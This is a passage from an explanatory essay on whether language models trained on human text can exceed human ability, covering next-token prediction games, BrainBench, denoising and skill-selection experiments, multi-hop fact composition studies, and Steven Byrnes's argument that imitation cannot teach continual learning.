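Part of the gap came from tokens that were fragments of words or punctuation, which people don't normally think about. When the researchers counted only tokens that were complete words, about 62% of the total, the gap shrank considerably. They could not tell whether this was because the fragments had confused people or because the filter removed other things that models do well, such as rare names.

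The second game tried to measure people's loss, which is harder, because nobody can write down a probability for each of 50,000 tokens. Instead, 54 people saw a passage and two candidates for the next token. One was real and the other came from GPT-2 small, an early language model. They gave the probability that a particular one was real. Someone who answers 80% considers that token four times as likely as the other. With enough such ratios, it is possible to recover the probability $h(y)$ that a person gives the real token $y$, since all their probabilities must add up to one:

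$$h(y) = \frac{1}{\sum_x h(x)/h(y)}$$

Suppose there were only three possible tokens, and a person thought the real one was twice as likely as the second and four times as likely as the third. Relative to the real token, the likelihoods are 1, 0.5 and 0.25, which sum to 1.75, so the person's probability for the real token is 1/1.75, or about 57%. With a full vocabulary, this method would take tens of thousands of questions per passage, so the researchers asked mainly about likely tokens and corrected for that selection.

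They converted the loss to perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means being as uncertain as someone choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. People again did worse than fairly small models such as GPT-2 large. The estimate is based on 120 passages and on the questionable assumption that participants answered in the way that would earn them the best score. It also tends to overrate predictors, especially those that differ a lot from GPT-2 small, which probably favoured the humans.

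By 2022, models were already better than people at predicting the next token, the task they were trained on. But they were much worse than people at most useful tasks, including reasoning and writing code. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) points out that a model may outpredict people because it stores more general knowledge, and may still be poor at planning. The average score also doesn't show which tokens the models predicted well. A model could gain its whole lead from names, set phrases and web page conventions without ever correctly predicting the result of an experiment.

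### Forecasting experiments

BrainBench tests the results-section example. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo and colleagues, 2024) uses it to compare language models with neuroscientists at predicting the outcomes of experiments. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) uses the same test and describes how it works. Each question presents two versions of an abstract from a recent issue of the *Journal of Neuroscience*, the original and one altered to report a different result. The human experts pick the version they think is real and rate their confidence. For a model, the researchers compute the perplexity of each version and count the version with the lower perplexity as the model's choice. The size of the difference measures the model's confidence. In the paper's illustration, the original has a perplexity of 1.459 and the altered version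 2.173.

The models chose correctly more often than the experts, and BrainGPT, a model that Luo and colleagues had trained further on the neuroscience literature, did even better. For both people and models, confident answers were more likely to be right, so the models were not just lucky on a few questions. This is good evidence that a system trained largely to predict text can be better than specialists at predicting experimental results. Like the models, these experts had to guess, whereas the scientists who wrote the abstracts had done the experiments and already knew the results.

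The test is still much easier than foreseeing a result, because somebody has already thought of the experiment and narrowed the outcome to two possibilities, one of which is true. A changed result may also fit the rest of the abstract slightly less naturally, which would raise the perplexity even for a model with no grasp of the biology. Models trained on scientific text written backwards also excelled at BrainBench. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* takes this to mean that language models learn patterns in general and need not process text as people do. This fits Yudkowsky's expectation that a machine trained to predict people would not think like them, but it leaves open how far learning these patterns amounts to understanding the brain.

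Forecasting world events would be a broader test. AGI Friday reports that Astral Codex Ten announced in 2026 that AI "superforecasters" had arrived, meaning systems comparable to the few people with the best records at predicting the news. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, will concede that he was wrong if AI forecasters don't far surpass the best humans within one to two years. AGI Friday puts the chance that they will soon be wildly superhuman at no more than about 15%. Even if they are, their success would not show what text prediction can do alone, because recent systems have usually had reward training too.

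### Predicting well and writing well

A perfect predictor of human text would continue an ordinary person's writing as that person would, mistakes included. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10. Suppose six in ten people on some forum write "10 cents" and the others write "5 cents". Training would push even a model that can solve the puzzle to give the wrong answer six times in ten, because the loss is lowest when the model matches the proportions in its data. At a low sampling temperature, it would give the wrong answer nearly every time.

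In *Goal oriented cognition in "a single forward pass"*, dxu and habryka discuss whether a model would reach human-level intelligence internally before its output could mirror human output. Habryka strongly predicts that it would develop many "vastly superhuman" abilities, such as knowing far more facts than anyone alive and writing code much faster. Kulveit is less sure that a model that predicts a mistake also has the correct answer. He argues that the simplest way to predict a systematic error is often to repeat the faulty process that produced it. A model that predicts "10 cents" by making the same hasty subtraction as people do has no better answer to elicit.

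Whether a model's knowledge shows in its writing also depends on the kind of text it is continuing. An astronomer's journal normally records where Mars was, so the best continuation gives the model's best estimate of Mars's position. The same is true of blood tests and experimental results. But when the text is an ordinary person's opinion about any of these, the best continuation repeats that person's errors. A model with a perfect theory of the new disease could therefore complete a case history accurately, yet continue a villager's letter about the disease with a remedy that doesn't work.

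A predictor may even write worse than the people it learned from. Any person with the right program can make a list of hashes, each followed by the text it was computed from. A commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* argued that a predictor producing such a list from scratch will write a random string followed by an unrelated text. It cannot work out a text from a hash, and training never rewarded it for choosing the text first and computing a matching hash.

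Another commenter under the same essay sets out an argument by the AI researcher Yann LeCun that errors compound in long outputs. In a chess commentary, an early ChatGPT might state that the queen had been captured when it hadn't. Chess books seldom make that mistake, so the model would then be continuing a kind of text it hadn't been trained on, and its moves would gradually turn into nonsense. Kulveit's *Bridging Predictive Minds* similarly finds that language models lack a tight loop between acting and perceiving the effects of their actions, though it also lists reasons why that loop may close. Other commenters replied that people make and correct slips all the time, and that a model could do the same if it could review its work. They also noted that chatbots already handle prompts that are unlike most text on the internet. LeCun's argument shows that good prediction doesn't guarantee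 good long answers, but not that long answers must go wrong.

### What elicitation can bring out

The easiest way to get better answers from a predictor is to change whose text it is predicting. If the bat-and-ball puzzle appears under a textbook's answer key heading, "5 cents" becomes by far the most likely continuation. This works as long as someone in the data gives the right answer in a recognisable setting.

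It is much less clear that a prompt can get a model to write better than any existing author. In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, the user titotal argued that a very advanced GPT trained only on human chess games would model the psychology of a great player like Magnus Carlsen, and would lose badly to the chess engine Stockfish. Tom Shlomi replied that texts often give the outcome before the events. If the game records state the winner before the moves, Shlomi argued, one could start the prompt with "This is a game which white wins" and get superhuman play from a good enough predictor.

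Shlomi's method does raise the standard of play, but probably by very little. By Bayes' rule, knowing that White won changes the probability of a move as follows:

$$P(\text{move} \mid \text{win}) = \frac{P(\text{move})\,P(\text{win} \mid \text{move})}{P(\text{win})}$$

Suppose human players find a brilliant move once in a thousand games, and that it wins 90% of the time, while their usual moves win 50%. Putting a win for White in the game's heading raises the probability of the brilliant move from 0.1% to 0.18%. The model would still nearly always play a usual move, because in most games that White wins, White played ordinary moves and Black played worse. A more demanding heading, such as one stating that White had beaten Stockfish a hundred times in a row, would raise the probability of brilliant moves further. But no human game in the data has such a heading, so the model would have to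 generalise well beyond that data.

Prompts of this kind can also fail because the model may predict that their claims are false. A commenter on *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* speculated that a model might produce a valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem, if the prompt announced a proof that people had checked extensively. But an accurate predictor would estimate who writes such sentences. On today's internet they are mostly people with mistaken proofs, and perhaps a few novelists, so the most likely continuation is a proof that fails.

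There are other ways to use what a model has learned besides asking it for text. The BrainBench researchers compared the probabilities their models gave to two finished texts, rather than asking the models to write a forecast. Developers can also train a model further to give the right answer rather than the one a person would probably write, most powerfully by rewarding correct answers. None of these methods can bring out an ability the model lacks, though extensive enough further training may create one.

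Christiano thinks that how much ability there is to bring out of a model depends on how its most useful thinking relates to the people it predicts. A model might forecast the outcome of a news story directly, using knowledge of the world it gained by learning to predict text. Or it might predict what a person would write while reasoning about the story step by step, and reach a good forecast because the person's steps are good. If the second forecast is better, an important part of the model's ability consists of copied human methods. In 2023, Christiano thought that each approach was better in some respects, but that copying human steps was more useful for most economically valuable work. He expected that a model near the theoretical limit of prediction would have almost no use for those steps, but that AI would transform the economy well before any model reached that limit.

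## The view that pooling many people's work beats each of them

A model can surpass each of its demonstrators by combining what different people already know, even if it has no ability that all of them lack. Abreu and colleagues name three ways this can happen. The model can cancel out people's scattered errors (denoising), answer each question as those who know the subject would (skill selection), or combine facts that different people know (skill generalisation). Cunningham (2023) had earlier derived five ways for an imitator to beat people, starting with the noise in their answers, in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*.

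The three mechanisms require different things of the crowd. Denoising works only if the right answer is the most common one. Selection can work with a less common answer, as long as the people who know it do most of the writing on that subject. Generalisation can work even if nobody knows the whole answer, as long as each part of it is known to at least one person.

### Cancelling scattered errors

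Suppose two people answer a multiple-choice question many times, and the right answer is B. Each chooses B 40% of the time. When wrong, one always chooses A and the other always chooses C. If both supply the same amount of training data, a perfect imitator gives B a probability of 40%, and A and C 30% each. At a temperature of 1, it is right 40% of the time, as the averaging proof (Proposition 1) requires. But pooling has made B the most common answer, so at a temperature near zero the model almost always gives it.

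Now suppose that both people choose A whenever they are wrong. A then has a probability of 60%, and at a temperature near zero the model is always wrong. The averaged data contain the right answer equally often in both cases, and only the spread of the errors differs:

| Temperature | Right answers, scattered errors | Right answers, shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 31% |
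| 0.1 | 90% | 1.7% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

A model trained only on the person who favours A would also always be wrong at a low temperature. Adding data from someone who is no more accurate makes the model always right, because the two people make different mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate denoising with a similar pair of demonstrators. They call low-temperature sampling a majority vote, though an answer with only 40% of the votes can win if it is the most common. They prove in Proposition 2 that the model beats its best demonstrator at every sufficiently low temperature if, and only if, always giving the most common answer would beat that demonstrator. This is because the model's average reward changes smoothly as the temperature falls to zero, so if the reward at zero is above the best demonstrator's, the reward at temperatures just above zero is too.

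Proposition 3 shows that denoising doesn't require more than one person. A single demonstrator might know the best answer but pick at random nine times in ten. With four options, they would choose the right answer 32.5% of the time (10% from knowledge and 22.5% from lucky guesses) and each wrong answer 22.5% of the time. A low-temperature imitator of this person would be right every time.

In Proposition 4, each of several experts is perfect in one field and guesses at random in all the others. The imitator beats every one of them at a low temperature if the test covers at least two of the fields. With ten experts and four options, one expert knows the answer to any given question and nine guess, so the right answer again gets 32.5% of the vote.

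But this depends heavily on the guesses being random. If two of the nine share a misconception and the other seven still guess, the misconception gets 37.5% and the right answer 27.5%, so the two outvote the one person who knows the answer.

A vote's accuracy therefore depends on how the demonstrators' mistakes are distributed, as well as on how many they make. Suppose the members of a group average 70%. If each member is right seven times in ten on every question, the vote is right every time. If they all know the same seven answers in ten and make the same mistakes on the rest, the vote scores 70% too. Zhang and colleagues found the same dependence in a small simulation. Five experts sorted 10,000 points into ten classes, each using a randomly distorted version of the true rule. A model trained on their labels beat the best of them when their rules differed enough and the temperature was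 low.

Abreu and colleagues tested denoising on facts about an invented world. They took a network of facts from Wikidata, a public database, and had GPT-4o-mini replace the real names with fictional ones, so that a language model could not have already learned the facts. The resulting network had about 25,000 entities and 54,500 facts, such as where someone died or who governs a place. Each simulated expert knew a fixed share of the facts and believed corrupted versions of the rest, in which another entity of the same type replaced the correct one. Abreu and colleagues generated paragraphs from each expert's beliefs using simple template sentences, then fine-tuned GPT-2 on ten million of these paragraphs.

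With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model completed over 80% of the facts correctly. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of the individual experts. On a typical fact, about 20 experts agreed on the correct answer, while the other 80 were spread over many wrong ones. Having many experts also makes it likely that at least one of them knows any given fact. If ten experts each know a random 20% of the facts, about 11% are unknown to all of them, and voting cannot recover those.

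The model was far better than any single expert but no better than the hundred experts voting together. Zhang and colleagues write that denoising gives no evidence that a model can produce novel solutions beyond a human expert's reach. An answer cannot become the most common one in the data unless people already give it.

Evidence from ordinary language models is less direct. Zhang and colleagues tested models with 163 million to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on questions about Wikipedia passages, and lower temperatures improved the answers. But they did not compare the models with the people who wrote their training text, and the improvement may have come from suppressing the models' own errors.

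*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4o drew lessons from up to 320 expert conversations and then wrote responses for new ones. With only a few conversations, its responses were erratic and scored near or below the experts' own. More conversations helped, which fits the idea that a model gains from pooling many examples of expert work. But GPT-4o read these conversations without training on them, and it could also draw on its earlier training.

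### When people make the same mistake

There is experimental evidence for the worry about shared errors. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small language models from scratch on worked mathematics problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In some datasets the wrong solutions contained random errors, and in others they all followed one false rule for each type of problem. In both cases, a model that only reproduced the proportions in its data would put half of the probability on the correct solution.

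When the errors in its training data were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59.0% of the probability, measured against every possible error. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, the figure was 48.8%. It fell just below half mostly because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter. When the model wrote out its single most likely solution, it was right 52.8% of the time after training with random errors and 35.5% after training with the false rule.

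The 59.0% exceeds the 50% expected of Proposition 1's ideal learner. A real model has to generalise from limited data, and here that seems to have favoured the truth a little even before any vote. Krestnikov suspected that the model favoured whichever system of answers was easier to compress, but two experiments designed to show this did not. Smaller models trained on the same data also showed no preference for the truth.

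The model favoured the false solution in 72% of pairs when the false rule outnumbered the correct one by 60 to 40, and in 90% when the ratio was 80 to 20. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models, which are much larger and are trained on far more varied text, but he points to TruthfulQA, an earlier test on which language models repeated falsehoods common among people.

### Answering as those who know would

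People tend to write about what they know, and an imitator can benefit from this without any vote. Consider a lawyer and a doctor who are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% in the other's. On an exam split equally between law and medicine, each scores 60%. Now suppose the lawyer writes 90% of the legal text in the training data and the doctor 90% of the medical text. On a legal question, the imitator gives the lawyer's answer nine times in ten and the doctor's once, so its accuracy is

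$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.84$$

The same holds for medicine, so the imitator scores 84% on the exam at a temperature of 1. Its probabilities still match its data exactly. The averaging proof doesn't cover this case because each expert's share of the text changes with the subject.

Theorem 2.1, by Abreu and colleagues, gives a condition that must hold for such an imitator to beat both of two experts, $a$ and $b$:

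$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[(r_x(f_a)-r_x(f_b))\,(g(a\mid x)-g(b\mid x))\big] > 0$$

Here $r_x(f_a)$ is the average reward that expert $a$ earns on question $x$, $g(a \mid x)$ is the share of the text on that question that $a$ wrote, and the average is over the test questions. The condition requires that, on average, the better expert on a question writes more of the text about it. For the lawyer and the doctor, the product is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 in law and −0.6 × −0.8 = 0.48 in medicine. If they wrote equal amounts in each field, the product would be zero. If they mostly wrote about each other's field, it would be −0.48, and their imitator would score 36%, well below either of them.

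The imitator's advantage over expert $a$ comes only from the times it answers as expert $b$, so beating $a$ requires the average of $g(b \mid x)(r_x(f_b)-r_x(f_a))$ to be positive. Beating $b$ requires the same inequality with $a$ and $b$ swapped. Adding the two inequalities proves the theorem.

The condition can hold even when the imitator does worse than the best person it imitates. Suppose the lawyer also has a medical degree and is right 90% of the time in both fields, while the doctor is right 80% of the time in medicine and 30% in law. With the same shares of the text as before, the average in the theorem is 0.20, which is positive. But the imitator scores only 82.5%, because mixing in the doctor's less accurate answers lowers its score below the lawyer's 90%.

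At a temperature of 1, the imitator's accuracy on any one question is a weighted average of its demonstrators' accuracies on that question, so it cannot exceed that of the best demonstrator. Selection can make a model competent in far more fields than any person, but surpassing specialists in their own fields takes denoising or some other mechanism.

In the selection experiment, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts of their invented world into 5,000 clusters, which served as fields of expertise. Each expert knew either 1% or 10% of the facts, concentrated in particular clusters. A setting called $\alpha$ controlled how closely experts stuck to what they knew. An expert with accuracy $s$ in a cluster wrote about each fact in it with probability $\alpha s + (1-\alpha)$. At $\alpha = 1$, an expert who knew nothing about a cluster never wrote about it, while at $\alpha = 0.8$ the same expert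 wrote about roughly a fifth of its facts.

With enough experts, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect, even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts. Accuracy rose steadily as $\alpha$ approached 1. Voting probably explains part of this result. If one expert knows a cluster and 99 others each write a fifth of its facts, the 99 produce about twenty times as much text about it as the expert does. The correct answer can still be the most common one if the 99 make different mistakes, and the wrong facts in this world were random substitutions. A misconception shared by all of them would have been a harder and more realistic test.

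In the theorem, people are weighted by how much they write, so a prolific few can outweigh a majority who write little. This probably helps on subjects such as contract law or enzyme chemistry, which few people write about without training. It helps less with diets or back pain, on which almost everyone has an opinion. The wording of a question also matters, because each writer's share of the text depends on the whole context. Doctors write a much larger share of the text that looks like a medical journal than of the text that looks like a fitness forum.

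### Combining what different people know

In the invented world of Abreu and colleagues, Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss, and the head of government there is Morrathis Voidstrider. Suppose one expert knows only the first fact and another only the second. Neither can name the head of government of the place where Glimmerhold died. A model trained on both experts' writing has both facts, but no example of anyone answering the question. So generalisation, unlike denoising and selection, does not assume that every test question could have appeared in training.

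Abreu and colleagues argue that a model trained to predict text can learn to join the facts because doing so is simpler than memorising the answers. Their training data include some two-step questions that a single expert could answer. A model can fit these by memorising every question with its answer, which takes one table entry per question. Or it can store only the single facts and look things up twice, first the place and then its head of government. This takes one entry per single fact, plus a fixed amount of storage for the procedure that joins them. Looking up twice is simpler if the two-step questions outnumber the single facts by at least that fixed amount. A learner that favours the simplest solution consistent with its data will then learn this procedure, which also works when the two facts come from different experts.

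Suppose ten people died in one town, and there are ten other facts about the town. These 20 facts make 100 two-step questions. If two experts divide both kinds of fact equally between them, each can answer 5 × 5 = 25 of the questions, so the training data can contain 50 answers. Storing the 20 facts and looking up two for each question is then simpler than memorising the 50 answers, provided the machinery for the lookups takes up less space than 30 entries. But if ten experts each know one death and one other fact about the town, they can answer only ten two-step questions in total, and memorising those ten answers is simpler. The more finely people specialise, the fewer examples of combining facts a model has to learn from.

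The experiment gave this argument only partial support. Abreu and colleagues used a larger model, Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, and trained it on single facts and up to 80,000 two-step examples, each within one expert's field. After training on all 80,000 examples, the model correctly answered 34% of the two-step questions that crossed fields, compared with 20% for a shortcut that ignored the first step and guessed a common answer to the second. The model recalled the single facts almost perfectly, so most of its errors came from failing to combine them.

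There were already more two-step examples than single facts (80,000 against about 54,500), so a learner that always chose the simpler solution should have done much better, unless joining facts is very complex. Accuracy also rose steadily with the number of examples, whereas a switch from memorising to combining would have produced a sudden jump. Describing the single facts in more varied words raised accuracy to 37%, while rephrasing the two-step examples made no difference.

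Letting the model write down the intermediate step helped much more. When it first named the place and then its head of government, it was right more than 60% of the time. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns generalisation back into selection, because each written step answers a question that some expert could have answered.

### Two-step questions in other language models

Later experiments suggest that silently joining facts is even harder than the 34% implies. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained models on the biographies of 100,000 fictional people, each with a friend and an enemy. Some people also appeared in examples that combined two facts, such as the birthday of somebody's friend. For the remaining people, a model could recall 97% of single facts but answer only about 1% of two-step questions.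 None of the nine ways of writing the combined examples raised this above 2%, although the best brought accuracy to 78% for people the examples covered.

Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models learned associations about particular people instead of a general method for combining facts. That may explain why the Llama model did better in the invented world, where entities in the test questions could already have appeared in other two-step examples. The models in the newer experiment had fewer than a billion parameters, but *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports a similar failure in GPT-4o. After learning two invented facts through fine-tuning, GPT-4o could not combine them without writing out its reasoning, but it could succeed when one was a real fact it had learned before fine-tuning.

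The training objective may be part of the difficulty. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) compared models trained to predict only the answers with models trained to predict every token, as language models normally are. A standard model trained on every token answered almost no two-step questions whose middle entity had never appeared in a two-step example. Zhang and Chen then built a model that goes through its layers twice and passes the middle entity to the second round. Two of its three versions answered these questions almost perfectly when trained only on the answers. With training on every token, accuracy rose and then declined, though the model could still recall both facts.

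General pretraining on real text does not quickly solve the problem either. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with up to eight billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens. The prompt gave three people's birth years, matched each of them with another person born in the same year, and asked for the birth year of one of those other people. Guessing among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time. The best models were right about 50% of the time, and most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of background text were added to the prompt.

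Much larger models do better. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested versions of DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron with their step-by-step reasoning switched off. It used questions such as "In what year was the director of Jaws born?", and kept only those for which the model knew each fact involved. The models answered between 37% and 64% of two-step questions correctly, but at most 12% of questions with four or more steps.

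Even these scores may overstate how well the models combine facts from different people. *Jaws* and its director are famous, so one author may have put the film and the director's birth year on the same page. Detkov and colleagues removed questions whose answers Wikidata linked directly to an earlier entity, but they could not check all of the models' training data.

When the prompt contained the necessary facts, all three models answered every two-step question correctly, even with invented names and 16 misleading chains of similar facts mixed in. They also answered at least 94% of three-step questions correctly. So a large model seems able to combine two people's knowledge quite reliably once both pieces are in its context, whether a user supplies them, a search finds them or the model writes them down itself. On six-step questions, accuracy fell to between 4% and 29%.

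All of these tests also specify which facts to combine. The question about Glimmerhold names the person and both relations, so the model only has to look them up in order. A chemist and a geologist may have results that would together solve some problem, but usually neither has written a question that joins them. Somebody first has to notice that the results belong together. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their setting is artificial and that their framework doesn't cover what they call skill discovery, which means acquiring abilities that can't be assembled from what the demonstrators already know.

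## The view that imitation cannot teach a machine to keep learning

Pooling many people's work can make a model better than each of them, but it doesn't explain how the model would keep improving afterwards. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (March 2026) that imitation can't teach a model to do this. He thinks a model can copy what a learner knows at some moment, but not the process of learning more. If so, a model might beat all its demonstrators when its training ends and still fall behind them later as they keep learning.

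### What Byrnes counts as learning

*What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. Byrnes requires more than this. His examples are the deep Q-network (a 2013 program that learned to play Atari games), AlphaZero (which learned chess by playing against itself), and the human brain over a lifetime. Each has a way of choosing its next action and a rule that improves its future performance by permanently changing its weights (the adjustable numbers in a network, or their equivalent in a brain).

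Learners of this kind gain new ways of understanding things as well as new facts. They can start from nothing and reach expert level, with each new skill building on earlier ones. They can also work out things nobody has shown them, as people did when they invented language and mathematics. Byrnes therefore doesn't count remembering a customer's preferences from last week as this kind of learning. He says no system of notes could give a 15-year-old what twenty years of work gives a 35-year-old expert.

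### Copying a learner and running one

Byrnes imagines training a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, to predict the actions of a deep Q-network as it gets better at the Atari game Breakout over a million steps. The developers then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play by itself. The deep Q-network would keep improving over the next ten million moves, but Byrnes expects the transformer would not.

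The deep Q-network stores what it learns in its weights. The frozen transformer has only its activations, the temporary numbers it computes from the moves or text in its context. To imitate the Q-network for long, it would have to reproduce in those activations the effect of millions of weight changes, each building on the ones before. Ordinary training finds the fixed computation that best fits the data, and Byrnes sees no reason to expect that computation to contain a whole second network with its own learning rule. Searching directly for a learning rule also takes a lot of computation. He estimates that even ambitious searches cover about 100 bits of choices, roughly the information in a dozen characters of text and far less than the source code of a learning algorithm contains.

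The difference matters less over short periods. Byrnes accepts that a frozen model can imitate a few steps of weight changes, and that future models might match what a group of human geniuses could do in one minute. He doesn't think they could match what the same group would do if sealed off for a hundred years. He also thinks language models are good at imitating an ordinary person, and that person after a month of studying category theory, a branch of mathematics, but can't imitate the month of study in a way that would carry over to a field missing from their training data.

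Byrnes says his argument does not imply that language models are stupid or prove that they can't reach superintelligence. He also leaves open how much of the best current models' ability comes from imitation, and whether somebody could build a real continual learner out of one. If somebody did, he argues, the further improvement would come from the code that keeps changing the weights.

### The AlphaZero test

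Byrnes had earlier put the same claim in testable form while discussing another researcher's proposal to build safe AI out of imitators. Researchers would train AlphaZero at chess until it reached a rating of 2500, about grandmaster level, and then stop. They would next train a transformer on the record of AlphaZero's improvement from 0 to 2500, arranged in whatever way works best. Then they would run the transformer on its own, with no weight changes and no games against itself, to see whether it could continue the improvement to 3500.

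In the standard Elo rating system, a player rated $d$ points below their opponent has an expected score per game of

$$E = \frac{1}{1+10^{d/400}}$$

For a gap of 1,000 points this is about 0.003, so the 2500 player would score about three points in a thousand games against the 3500 player.

Copying the 2500 version is easy because it is a fixed rule for turning positions into moves. Ordinary behavioural cloning can learn such a rule without repeating the training that produced it. The proposal's author made this point, saying that AlphaZero's elaborate training is needed only when starting from nothing, and Byrnes agreed that a finished version is easy to copy.

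But the record contains no moves by a 3500 player. AlphaZero would have found such moves by playing millions more games, searching ahead with thousands of queries to its network and adjusting the network's roughly 30 million weights based on who won. A designer could label each game with the player's rating, as Maia-3's designers did, and then prompt the transformer for the moves of a 3500 player. The transformer might extrapolate a little from the mistakes that disappear as players improve, but its training data doesn't contain the ideas that separate a 3500 player from a 2500 player.

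The proposal's author, like Byrnes, at first rejected the idea that the transformer would reach 3500, calling it "certainly false." They later said they had meant present methods, and that a future imitation learner would succeed. But they added that for a fair comparison it should have AlphaZero's game simulator and play about as many games as AlphaZero did. This test is much easier than Byrnes's, which ruled out practice games.

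Another commenter described how a language model could follow AlphaZero's method in text, using Go as the example. A board has 361 points, so writing out the board and an estimate of how good each move is would take a few hundred tokens. A context of 200,000 tokens could then hold about 200 boards, enough for the 14 most promising moves and 14 replies to each. The model would compare the resulting positions, write down better estimates and train on them. Byrnes had no particular objection, because training on the estimates changes the model's weights. Without that training, looking ahead might still improve single moves, but the model would begin the next game with the same judgement as before.

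### Whether a better imitator would learn to learn

One objection is that people learn, so a good enough imitation of a person should learn too. Byrnes accepts this for an ideal imitator. Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method that considers every possible computer program and favours short ones that fit the data, would eventually find the deep Q-network's own program and could keep running it. But no real computer can do this, and a transformer is limited to a much narrower set of computations.

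The proposal's author replied that Byrnes must then be objecting to current algorithms, and suggested that designers could write down a family of learning algorithms and use imitation to find the one that best matches how a person learns. Byrnes agreed that this could work in principle if the family included human learning. But the author also accepted that imitation would need a great continual learning algorithm to begin with. That concedes most of Byrnes's point, because imitation would then only adjust a learning process that somebody had already built.

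Another commenter thought the essay blamed imitation for a weakness of transformers. A transformer with a given number of layers can carry out only about that many steps of learning in one pass, whether it was trained by imitation or reward. This criticism seems right, and Byrnes said in the comments that his reasoning also rules out using reward to teach a model to keep learning after its weights are frozen. His argument therefore applies to any model with frozen weights, not just those trained by imitation.

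Some networks avoid this limit on steps by carrying a memory forward from one step to the next. Byrnes granted that such a network could in principle use a memory of a billion numbers to hold another network's weights and update them. But he strongly doubted that training would ever produce this solution, or that it would run with a reasonable amount of computation.

### Notes in place of changed weights

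*Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay from early 2026, argues that for most practical purposes a model can write down what it learns instead of changing its weights. After each task, it would write short notes that stay in its context, such as a company's preference for German, and longer documentation to look up when needed. If a million-token context has 500,000 tokens free for notes, and the model adds 1,000 tokens after each of ten tasks a day, the space would last 50 days. By then, a new version of the model might be able to shorten the old notes to make room for new ones.

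Current models are not very good at writing or using such notes. The essay suggests rewarding a model for how well fresh copies of it perform later tasks with its notes, with a penalty for longer notes, but the author had not tried this. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* observes that memory aids leave the model unchanged. It also presents the case that they might be enough anyway, by analogy with aeroplanes, which fly without flapping their wings.

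Byrnes answers with a thought experiment in which a language model is trained on text with all linear algebra removed, then given linear algebra textbooks in its context. He predicts that the model could not answer hard questions that go beyond the books. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrices and matrix multiplication first, and the model has none of this in its weights. It would have to work out all these concepts again for every token it writes, using a limited number of layers. Its own notes wouldn't help, because it would have to understand those from scratch too. A human student can use her notes because studying has changed her brain by the time she rereads them.

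One commenter replied that writing removes the limit on the number of steps. The model can write down a conclusion it reaches in its last layers, and its first layers can then process that text. Reward training might teach the model to write explanations that it can take in quickly. Byrnes answered that the textbooks already contain good explanations, and he didn't think any textbook could make eigenvectors clear in one pass. Both expected current models to fail the test, which nobody had run.

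Two results from the previous section bear on this. Detkov and colleagues' models mostly failed six-step questions when they could not reason in writing, even with every fact in the prompt. This fits Byrnes's claim that a model can take only a limited number of dependent steps in a single pass. But the model in Abreu and colleagues' experiment did much better when it wrote down the intermediate step, as Byrnes's critics would expect. Neither result settles the dispute, because looking up a chain of facts is much easier than understanding a new branch of mathematics.

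*Prosaic Continual Learning* prompted a similar disagreement. It says that Claude can learn a made-up game from its rules and a few examples, and could improve by keeping notes on its mistakes. A commenter wanted a harder test, in which a model learns chess from its context to the level of the best humans, using about as much data as they do, and didn't think larger models were on course to pass it. An assistant can probably learn from notes where a company keeps its files, but Byrnes means something closer to learning chess. Even so, the commenter who defended written reasoning against Byrnes thought AI research might not need learning of that depth, because models already know most of the relevant fields.

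### Retraining on a model's own work

Developers can also change a model's weights, but at present they usually do this by building a new version, which is slow and expensive. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, compares this to relearning to drive from the first lesson in order to learn parallel parking. Training only on the new material is cheaper but can erase older abilities, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

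The safety proposal weakly favoured a bet that occasional fine-tuning on a model's own reasoning would be enough for continual learning. *Prosaic Continual Learning* likewise points out that new versions arriving every day or every hour would be practically the same as continual learning. Byrnes accepts that such a system would count as continual learning under his definition, because its code would keep changing the weights. Its success therefore wouldn't refute his essay, but it would make the essay matter much less, because a developer could start with a model that learned from people and add continual learning afterwards.

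Byrnes also doubts that it would work, because he thinks a closed group of language models could not invent useful new concepts and train them into their own weights. A commenter cited a recent mathematical system as evidence against this. Byrnes replied that the system relied on Lean, a program that checks whether proofs are valid, whereas people made progress in mathematics long before such programs existed. Otherwise, he was content to wait and see. Doc-to-LoRA, a method that the company Sakana published in February 2026, did not change his mind either. It uses one network to read a document and directly produce a small change to another network's weights. He thought this was a cool idea, but not continual learning in his sense.

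### Algorithm distillation

The experiment closest to Byrnes's Breakout example predates his essay. In *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022), Laskin, Wang and colleagues recorded reinforcement learning agents as they improved at many related tasks. They then trained a transformer to predict each action from the actions and rewards before it. The agents performed better later in each record, so the transformer had to predict their improvement to predict their actions accurately. It then attempted new tasks with its weights frozen.

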